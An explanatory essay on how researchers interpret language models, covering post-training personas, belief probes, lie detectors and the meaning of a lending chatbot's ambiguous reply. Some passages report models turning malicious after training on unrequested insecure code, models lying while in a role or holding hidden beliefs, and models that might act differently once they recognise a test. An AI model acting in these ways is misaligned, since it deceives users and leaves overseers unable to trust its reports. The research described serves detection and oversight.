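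A small calculation shows how the prompt could make such a difference. Suppose a model initially treats a careful Assistant as nine times as likely as a malicious one, and a malicious character is 20 times as likely to slip a flaw into code unasked. One example of unrequested insecure code changes the odds from 9:1 to 9:20, raising the probability of malice from 10 to about 69 per cent. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would be about equally likely to supply it, and the odds would not change. Marks and colleagues think post-training probably isn't *only* this kind of updating. They cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

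Evidence from inside models supports part of the account. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a component in OpenAI's GPT-4o that became more active after this kind of harmful training. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. The component also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents, so the harmful training apparently drew on something the model had already learned. Marks and colleagues compare this to how evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different animals.

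Post-training changes how a model processes text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared a model before and after post-training. After post-training, concepts that fit the Assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, were active while the model was still processing the user's message.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour personas can explain. Components that survive from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may overestimate how common they are. Networks that learned chess and Go purely through self-play also pursued goals without any human characters to draw on, and longer post-training might lead language models to do the same. Developers have been moving towards longer post-training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

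In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip. Heads meant the Assistant would get a harmless probability problem, and tails meant it would be asked to help poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The version without post-training gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected what the model wrote as the user.

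Saphra's warning applies here too, because people can imagine a character to fit almost any output. Marks and colleagues attribute some unhumanlike mistakes, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to a model's limited ability to play its character. They may be right, but this makes their account harder to refute. The experiments with insecure code are better evidence, because changing only the prompts had the effect the account predicts.

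### Same weights, different pasts

All these explanations face an objection. Suppose two lenders use the formula with weights of 2 and −3. One got the weights by training its system on loan records, while a manager at the other typed them in on a hunch. Any given applicant will get the same score from both. If a system's history makes no difference to its outputs, it is hard to see how it could help explain them.

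A system's training history can affect an output only through what it leaves behind. Someone who knows the weights, the input and any random draw can calculate the output without knowing anything about training. But people also ask why the system has those weights, and its history helps answer that. The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. Suppose a terrorist wires a bomb to the ignition of a general's car, and the general later turns the key. Turning the key is the triggering cause of the explosion. The terrorist's wiring is the structuring cause, because it explains why turning the key caused an explosion instead of starting the engine. If a mechanic had wired another car the same way by mistake, it would explode too, but the police would still want to know whether the wiring was deliberate.

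In the language-switching case, the message about the sleepless night was the trigger, and the mismatched conversations were the structuring cause. If the same weights had arisen by accident, the message would still have produced the Russian reply, but deleting mismatched conversations would not have prevented it from happening again.

Knowing a system's training history also helps people predict its outputs when they can't work them out from the weights. Someone who knows that a lender's records come from a recession has a reason to test the formula on borrowers from ordinary years. The second lender's formula would fail on the same borrowers because its weights are identical, but knowing its origin wouldn't give anyone a reason to run that test.

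A system's training history can also explain why it is usually right. The first lender's formula predicts defaults fairly well because training adjusted it to fit records of past defaults. If the second lender's formula does equally well, that is because the manager was lucky or knew something about borrowers, not because the formula was fitted to records.

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a claim's origin as if it settled whether the claim is true. A borrower would commit it by arguing that missed payments can't be evidence of default because the −3 came from recession records. Missed payments might be just as good a sign in ordinary years. But the borrower could fairly say that recession records give the lender little reason to rely on the −3 now, and ask for better evidence. When a claim comes with a proof that anyone can check, like the refutation of the Exponential Time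 Hypothesis, its origin is no reason to ask for more evidence.

Citing a system's origin is a legitimate way to explain how it came to behave as it does, because that question is about its origin. People risk a fallacy when they use the answer to settle a different question, such as whether the behaviour is justified.

### What training selected a state for

Dretske, Ruth Millikan and other philosophers argued that even what a system's state represents depends on its history, specifically on what evolution or learning selected it for. This family of views is called teleosemantics. A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. If it snaps at a pellet, we want to say that something in its brain has misrepresented the pellet. As with Fodor's dogs and badly lit horses, the state's present responses don't settle what it is supposed to pick out. Its history might,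 because the response helped the frog's ancestors survive by catching food.

A representation, in the sense used for the Othello network, must be something that can be wrong, and selection during training offers a standard for when it is. Training preserved the network's "mine" and "yours" states because moves based on them were more often legal when the states matched the board. When researchers altered a state so that it no longer matched the board, they made it false by that standard.

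On this view, two systems with the same weights could differ in what their states represent. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, an exact replica of him. The replica would walk and talk as he did, but Davidson held that it could not mean anything by its words because it had never learned them. Similarly, an Othello network whose weights came together by accident would make the same moves as the trained one, but its states would have no function from selection, so they could not misrepresent the board. The explanation "It played there because it represented that disc as its own" would be true only of the trained network.

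Many people find this hard to accept, since every experiment on the two networks would give the same result. They may prefer a theory on which a state's content depends on what it does now, including how the rest of the system uses it, as Landau and Keren partly hold. The theories have different implications only for accidental duplicates, which hardly ever occur among real models. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets weights copied from trained ones, and Millikan's theory allows copies to inherit the functions of their originals.

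A more practical difficulty is whether training is the right kind of selection. Evolution favours some members of a varied population, while training repeatedly adjusts a single network. For Dretske, learning must strengthen a state's effects *because* of what the state indicates. Training can do that, but it doesn't for every state. The leftover neurons in image networks helped early in training and did little afterwards. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that a trait's function depends on the recent selection that maintained it, which would suggest that those neurons had lost their function.

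Selection can also leave a state's content unclear, because different accounts of that content can appeal to the same training history. In the story of the tank photographs, training strengthened a response to sunshine because the sunny photographs were labelled "friendly". Suppose the network then classifies a friendly tank photographed under cloud as an enemy. Karen Neander, who thought the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving, might say that the network correctly represented a dull scene but then misclassified the tank. Millikan, who thought the frog's state represents food, might say that the network misrepresented the tank.

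The language-switching case raises the same choice. The mismatched conversations would have strengthened the "Russian" state because it indicated in those conversations that the original user had written in Russian. If a native English speaker wrote the message about the vodka, a selection theorist could say the model misrepresented the user. Someone who looked only at how the state responds now might say the state correctly represented English that sounded translated.

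## How does context bear on what an output means?

Philosophers can agree on every fact about the "Russian" state and still disagree about what it represented. The meaning of an ordinary reply can be similarly hard to settle. Suppose a language model on a lender's website tells a customer, "That shouldn't be a problem." She may take this to mean she will get her loan. Whether she is right depends on what she asked, what the lender instructed the model to do, and perhaps what the model believed. Philosophers have asked how anyone could work out a stranger's beliefs from scratch, and historians and critics have asked how to read a text in its setting.

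### Starting from scratch with Karl

In 1973 Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could come to understand a speaker whose language she did not know at all, a task he called radical interpretation. The interpreter can observe only the speaker's behaviour and surroundings. If he says "Es regnet" whenever it rains, she will guess that the words mean "It's raining". But they could mean "It's sunny", if he is wrong about the weather every time. To work out what he means, she has to assume something about what he believes.

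Davidson's answer was a principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right and that his beliefs mostly fit together. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add that the interpreter has to start with the right questions, such as whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, rather than questions about monetary policy. The speaker can therefore still be wrong about a great deal.

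David Lewis replied in 1974 by imagining an interpreter who knows far more. This interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his thoughts, and must work out his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Lewis did not think anyone could do this in real life, because nobody knows that much about a person's brain. Chalmers points out that researchers come much closer with a neural network, because they can read its weights and activations and run it to see what it would do in other circumstances.

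Full access to a network still gives an interpreter less than Lewis allowed. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) explains that Lewis's interpreter may also use facts about the surroundings and past of Karl, the person being interpreted. Suppose Karl sees someone sneaking through the shadows and can't make out that it is Bernard. We can say that Karl believes Bernard is sneaking about only because we know who is there. Similarly, a hiring system might rate "the applicant in this file" as unsuitable. Whether it has rated April or someone else depends on whose data a clerk put in the file, which can't be determined from the weights.

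Lewis's version of charity also takes the past into account, by attributing to Karl the mistakes we would have made with his evidence and training. A language model whose training data ends in 2025 may name someone who left office in 2026 as the current minister. The charitable reading is that the model has an out-of-date belief, not that it uses the former minister's name for somebody else.

### One umbrella, two sets of beliefs

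Even with all these facts, several sets of beliefs and desires may fit equally well. On Elliott's account, Lewis's main requirement is that attitudes match their usual causes and effects. A state is an intention to raise a hand only if it typically makes the hand go up, and beliefs and desires should together lead to actions that make sense given both. In a simplified version, Lewis represented beliefs as probabilities and desires as utilities, which are numbers that measure how good each outcome would be.

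Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work. On this picture, she takes it if

odds of rain × (gain if it rains ÷ nuisance if it stays dry) > 1

Two interpreters explain why a woman takes an umbrella. One says that she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and that staying dry in the rain is worth three times the nuisance of carrying an umbrella for nothing. The other says that she puts the odds of rain at only 1 to 3 but hates getting wet, so staying dry is worth nine times the nuisance. Multiplying the odds of rain by the relative value of staying dry gives 3 in both cases (1 × 3 and ⅓ × 9), so both explanations fit her choice.

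Changing the forecast doesn't make the two interpreters' predictions differ. If a better forecast divides the odds of rain by six, both products fall to 0.5, and both interpreters predict that she will leave the umbrella at home. They would also agree under any other forecast, because it multiplies both odds by the same amount.

The interpreters could offer a person a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if a coin lands heads. Someone who thought rain had a 50 per cent chance would have no preference, while someone who thought it had a 25 per cent chance would choose the coin bet. (This assumes that a dollar is worth as much to them in the rain as in the sun.) Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this method fails for language models, which can't receive the payment and might not care about money if they could.

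When two interpretations fit equally well, Lewis chose between them using what Elliott calls principles of humanity. By these principles, we should prefer the interpretation whose attitudes would be reasonable for someone who has lived that person's life. If it has rained on one day in four wherever the woman has lived, the second interpretation is better. Lewis also ruled out interpretations that give someone a basic craving for a saucer of mud, the want that puzzled Anscombe.

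It is much harder to say what would be reasonable for a language model. Its history is its training, and people have little sense of what something should want after predicting trillions of words and being rewarded for its answers. The tie-breakers come from our everyday understanding of one another, so they become less reliable the less we understand a system. Graff's doubt about whether such systems have concerns we would recognise applies here too.

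When rival accounts tie, we don't always need to choose between them. Lewis compared the contents of beliefs to the numbers on a temperature scale, which people assign to keep track of how hot things are. Celsius and Fahrenheit use different numbers for the same temperature. Some rival accounts of a model's beliefs may differ only in this way, but the two accounts of the umbrella differ on whether the woman thinks rain is as likely as not. They could differ on this even if they described every step in her brain the same way, whereas the rival explanations of the XOR network differed on the steps themselves.

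### A log of thoughts

Chalmers proposes a practical version of Lewis's project that he calls thought logging. A second system would monitor a network and record its propositional attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might include the program's goal of winning, the probability of 0.8 it assigns to winning if it moves its queen to f8, its resulting goal of making that move, and the move itself.

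Most tools for looking inside networks find concepts, but Chalmers argues that this is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition doesn't show the system's attitude toward it. If a lender's model represents that it often refuses members of some group, a regulator would want to know whether the model believes this, is supposing it for the sake of argument, or has it as a goal.

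Some methods go beyond identifying concepts. Meng and colleagues located the activations in a language model that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in", then edited the model so that it answered "Rome". The edit only partly resembled a change of belief. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", it didn't supply the Eiffel Tower. Feng and colleagues built probes that first identify names and countries in a text, then detect which name the model has tied to which country. These probes can recover a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only because the researchers designed them for names and countries.

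A complete log of a system's attitudes would be endless. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or pigs can fly, and any other sentence could replace "pigs can fly". Chalmers suggests recording only attitudes that are active or important, and recording the reasons for them by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. Those links would be the most useful part for a customer who had been refused a loan.

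Chalmers defines attitudes broadly enough to avoid the question of whether networks have minds. We can say, without supposing that a thermostat thinks, that it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. But logging a network's attitudes still requires a test for when an internal state counts as a belief, even in this broad sense.

### What would count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, which a state can meet to varying degrees. The first is accuracy. If a model has beliefs, they should be mostly true on subjects it has had every chance to learn about, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain its success. The second is coherence. A model that believes Paris is in France should not also believe that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change whether the model believes it.

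Uniformity requires the model to mark truth in the same way for cities as for plants or numbers. Otherwise, researchers could not use what they learned from settled questions to read the model's beliefs about unsettled ones. Finally, the model must use the state as a belief. Suppose someone asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple outside to stay dry. If researchers alter the state that marks "umbrellas keep people dry" as true, the model should give worse advice.

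These conditions grew out of failures. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, and the probes did well on subjects they had not seen in training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b. Depending on the layer, the probes classified 81 to 83 per cent of scientific statements correctly. When the researchers added "not" to the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing. After further training that included the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies, accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

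Another method, from Burns and colleagues, relies on coherence and needs no list of true statements. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and penalises it by

(1 − p₁ − p₂)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two sentences. The first term pushes them to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. But a probe can also do well by giving 0.99 to every sentence without a "not" and 0.01 to every sentence with one. Its penalty is 0² + 0.01² = 0.0001, although its outputs don't depend on whether the sentences are true. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method, most of their probes did roughly this, and their accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent.

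Adding negated sentences to the training data helps with this fault. But researchers can train and test probes only on statements whose truth they are sure of, and among those statements, truth correlates with being widely believed, easy to look up and acceptable to say. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would pass the tests, but it would mislead people about disputed questions, where they most want to know what a model believes.

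Even a very accurate probe might not be reading beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong, then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them, and he goes on buying shares according to his own bad predictions. To show that a probe reads beliefs, we therefore need evidence that the system uses what the probe reads, as well as evidence that the probe is accurate.

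### Beliefs in character

Instructions can also change what a model asserts. A model that normally says the Moon landing was real may say the government filmed it on a set if told to play a conspiracy theorist. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, some given normally and some in one of 15 roles, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. The paper counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an ordinary assistant.

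That definition rests on a choice about which context fixes a model's beliefs, and nothing inside the models required that choice. The researchers made it for safety, because users read the same falsehood whichever role produced it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) leaves more room for the possibility that a role changes what a model believes. It tries to distinguish a model that merely plays a role from one that has adopted the role's beliefs, by comparing claims that people of the character's era believed with claims they would have rejected.

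Von Klinski and colleagues scored earlier probes by how often they ranked a true answer above a false one, where guessing would give 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, most scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came after instructions to play a role and no true answer did, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instructions. The researchers therefore put both kinds of answer after the same role-playing instructions. The score of one probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

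A further test suggested why. The researchers asked the model for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared how the probes ranked the correct answer in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rank the wrong answer higher, apparently because they detected whether an answer followed instructions. The exception gave reversed results on several other tests. The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts, including some for which the model had instructions to answer wrongly. This probe scored 0.98 on the role-playing answers, even when the instructions were the same.

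This is a real improvement, but it came from removing the confusions the researchers had thought of. On another model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for known confusions and still scored only 0.17 on the role-playing answers, so something else was misleading it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) introduced that probe and tested it and three other detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. All the detectors that used activations or word probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only told to lie. Cooney concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

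### Believing and going along with it

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that better probes of the present kind would still miss the important distinction between belief and what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. People often act on something without believing it. In Bratman's example, a man planning building work assumes the cost will be at the top of the estimated range because he is worried about running out of money. He accepts the higher figure for planning, but would name a lower one if someone offered him a bet on the actual cost.

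An accepted claim guides action, can apply to many subjects and has to fit with other claims, so it could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. According to Friedman and Duede, a belief differs in that it responds to evidence and stays the same from one context to another. Acceptance changes with what is at stake. To tell belief from acceptance, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and watch what the system does.

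Raising the stakes is not enough by itself, because it can change what a model does without changing what it believes. Suppose a model is 95 per cent sure of an applicant's income whatever the size of the loan, a mistake would cost a tenth of the loan, and checking costs 20. For a loan of 1,000, the expected cost of not checking is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so checking isn't worthwhile. For a loan of 100,000, it is 0.05 × 10,000 = 500, so checking is worthwhile.

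A better test would look for a second action that depends on the applicant's income but not on the size of the loan. Suppose a lender instructs a model to draft offers using the income that applicants state, which is 35,000 a year in every file. In half of the files, the payslips show about 673 a week, which matches the stated income. In the rest, they show about 481 a week, or 25,000 a year. After writing each draft, the model has to find the applicant's tax record in a set of folders sorted by actual income, opening as few folders as possible.

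| Change to the file | If the model believes the income in its draft | If it only accepts that income |
|---|---|---|
| Payslips show 25,000 instead of 35,000 | Changes the draft and looks in the folder for 25,000 | Keeps 35,000 in the draft but looks in the folder for 25,000 |
| Loan rises from 1,000 to 100,000 | Keeps the same income and folder, perhaps after more checking | May stop using 35,000 in the draft, but looks in the same folder |

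The folder serves the same purpose as the bet on the building work. With ten folders, a model picking at random would start with the right folder one time in ten, so it would be very unlikely to do so twenty times in a row. The researchers could also add a note to some files saying that the payslips belong to another applicant. A model that treats payslips as evidence of income should then ignore them, while one that only matches numbers would not. This would make the experiment what Friedman and Duede, following Deborah Mayo, call a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail.

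A model that recognised it was being tested might behave differently in real use, and it might not treat medical records the way it treats incomes. Friedman and Duede accept such limits and think researchers should claim only what they have tested. They list four things to vary: the model's weights and standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools available, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can use.

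Changing several things at once can make a result hard to interpret. Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on matters such as banning single-use plastics, and checked whether they chose single-use or reusable utensils. After the models read about the topic or debated it, both their stated views and their choices often shifted. Friedman and Duede reasonably present this as a useful result that needs no theory of belief. But reading an article both adds evidence and changes the context, so the experiment can't show whether the models had changed their minds or were going along with the latest material.

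Friedman and Duede object to how researchers now use internal tools, not to the tools themselves. They borrow a neuroscience example about fish that navigate by generating an electric field. Researchers had exposed the fish to signals across the whole body and learned a good deal about how the fish respond to one another. They realised that prey produce narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt, and they then discovered the mechanism that filters them. Similarly, someone could record a model's activations during the folder test and train a probe to predict which folder it opens, rather than which income it writes in the draft. The tests with role-playing and square brackets already follow this approach, since they separate truth from things that usually accompany it.

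### "That shouldn't be a problem"

Even if researchers knew everything a model believed, they would still need to know what its reply meant. Suppose a customer filling in a form on a lender's website told the site's model that she had missed two payments last year while she was in hospital, and that she had only a photo of the hospital's letter. She asked whether that was okay, and the model replied, "That shouldn't be a problem." Its instructions told it to help customers finish the form and not to predict decisions. A week later, the lender refused her because of the missed payments, and she felt that the model had misled her.

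One way critics and historians have developed to read a sentence like this is the hermeneutic circle, an idea from the theory of interpretation associated with Wilhelm Dilthey and Hans-Georg Gadamer. Readers understand a part of a text through the whole and the whole through its parts, so they have to go back and forth. "That" could refer to the photo or the missed payments. If the model's next sentence was "You can upload it under Documents", the reply as a whole seems to be about paperwork, which suggests that "that" means the photo. If she had already asked twice whether missed payments would count against her, the conversation as a whole might suggest that it means the payments.

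Gadamer added that readers bring their own history to a text and can't simply set it aside. The customer was afraid that her missed payments would ruin her application, so she was ready to hear that they wouldn't. A loan officer who handles attachments all day might never notice that reading.

R. G. Collingwood, a philosopher who also worked as an archaeologist, held that nobody can know what a statement means without knowing what question it answers. In his *Autobiography* (1939), a man whose car won't start tests a spark plug and finds it all right. His finding answers the question of whether that plug is to blame, but not the broader question of why the car won't start. Collingwood concluded that two statements contradict each other only if they answer the same question. The model's reply therefore contradicts the lender's refusal if it was answering a question about the missed payments,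 but not if it was answering one about the photo.

People explaining a language model's output often have the prompt on record, which is a great advantage over historians, who usually have to reconstruct the question from scraps of evidence. But the words of the prompt may not settle which question the model answered, since a prompt like "Is that okay?" is as ambiguous as the reply.

The historian Quentin Skinner argued that understanding a text also means recovering what its writer was *doing* in writing it. He drew on J. L. Austin's work on speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as promising or warning. If a policeman tells a skater that the ice over there is very thin, a listener could understand every word and still miss the point by not realising it was a warning. Skinner wanted historians to study the conventions and arguments of a writer's time so that they could tell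 whether the writer, in a remark about princes, was repeating a commonplace or attacking one.

The model's reply could have been permission to send a photo, reassurance to a worried customer, or a promise about the result. The lender had instructed the model not to predict decisions, which makes a promise less likely. Permission fits the instructions well, since a photo would help the customer finish the form. The deployment matters too, because the same reply would not have given anyone permission if the lender had been using the conversation as an exercise for new staff.

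### When there may be no author

Skinner's method is to recover a writer's intentions, but this reply may not have had a writer in his sense. The lender's employees intended customers to finish the form, but they didn't choose the sentence. The model's developers trained it to be helpful without having this customer in mind. The model produced the words, but whether it intended anything by them is as open as whether it had reasons.

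The reply can still do some of what it did even if we can't say whether the system intended anything. A traffic light on a timer gives drivers permission to go, although nobody intends a particular driver to go at a particular moment. It can do this because engineers set up the system and everyone knows how to treat a green light. In the same way, the customer could reasonably take the reply as permission to send a photo, because the lender had set up the chat to answer such questions. Collingwood's question still applies if we take it to be the one the customer asked and the lender had undertaken to answer, and we can still compare the parts with the whole.

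Descriptions that depend on the model's attitudes are less secure. The reply may have reassured the customer, but saying that the model was trying to calm her is a claim about its goals. Calling the reply a lie requires knowing that the model believed the missed payments would count against her, which again calls for probes and behavioural tests.

Researchers can test how context affected an output by changing one part of it and running the model again. Suppose a model has been instructed to help customers finish a form. A customer mentions missed payments and a photo, and the model replies "That shouldn't be a problem" in 80 runs out of 100. If it still says this in 78 runs when she doesn't mention the missed payments, but in only 5 when she doesn't mention the photo, the reply was probably about the photo. If removing the instruction cuts the number to 30, the instruction also affected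 the reply. These tests would show what the wording depended on, which is much of what people want to know when they ask what an author intended, but not that anything intended it.

### Many readings of the same reply

*Computational hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, February 2026) argues that systems that generate text and images face three problems familiar from the humanities, which it calls situatedness, plurality and ambiguity. Situatedness means that an output has meaning only in some context. *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, meant something different to its first American readers than it does to readers today. Plurality means that several readings can be valid at once, since what one community regards as bias may be part of another's values. Ambiguity means that readings naturally conflict, and that resolving every conflict may spoil the work, as it would a poem.

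Some writers call language models "context machines" because these models use the context so far to predict what comes next. They also compare a model's attention mechanism to the hermeneutic circle, in which readers return to the parts of a text with a new understanding of the whole. The comparison is only partly right. As Herrmann and Levinstein describe these models, information flows from earlier words to later ones, so a model that reaches the end of a sentence can't go back and revise the activations it computed at the beginning. Its later activations can represent the opening words differently, or it can write a new interpretation of them in a chain of thought, but the earlier activations stay the same.

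Kommers and colleagues derive three principles for evaluating these systems. Tests should be iterative, covering a whole exchange instead of a single prompt. They cite a finding that people see a chatbot's sympathetic replies as building a relationship only after several turns. Tests should also include people, since meaning arises partly from how people use an output. Finally, tests should measure the cultural context as well as the output, for example by recording how viewers in China and America judge the same video.

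A lender could apply all three by showing realistic conversations to customers from different backgrounds and asking what they would do next. If a third of them stopped worrying about their missed payments, the lender would have a reason to change the instructions, even if the model had been answering a question about a photo. A test that scored single replies as correct or incorrect could miss this effect.

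But Kommers and colleagues write mainly about cultural works, where several readings can coexist without harm. For example, two readers can disagree about whether Andy Warhol's soup cans celebrate consumerism. When people act on an output, as in a loan decision, they often need to know which reading is right, or at least who should bear the consequences of the wrong one.

Context can settle what an output means when the competing readings differ on something people can check. If the output could refer to either the photo or the missed payments, the lender can rerun the conversation and see which reading better fits the results and the model's next sentence. If the rerun, the next sentence and the instructions all favour the photo, little is left to dispute except whether the lender should have foreseen the misunderstanding.

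Context is less helpful when interpreters can keep adding to it. Someone could connect the same reply to the cheerful style of corporate websites, the lender's wish for more customers, the preferences of the people who rated the model's answers, or a friendly banker in a novel from its training data. Each reading has some support, and all may be true because they answer different questions. Kommers and colleagues accept that the range of possible readings is far too large to search, and say that an interpreter narrows it by stating a perspective in advance. Stating a perspective makes a reading easier to discuss, but it doesn't show that the reading identifies what produced the reply.

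Suppose a lender's chatbot replies "That shouldn't be a problem" when asked about a photo. An explanation of that reply should predict how the model would respond under other conditions. If the preferences of the raters who helped train the model explain the reply, the model should be just as agreeable on a website that has no form to finish. If the lender's wish for customers explains it, the model should become less agreeable when the lender's instructions change. Both tests require the original conversation, because nobody could tell from the reply alone whether it was about the photo.
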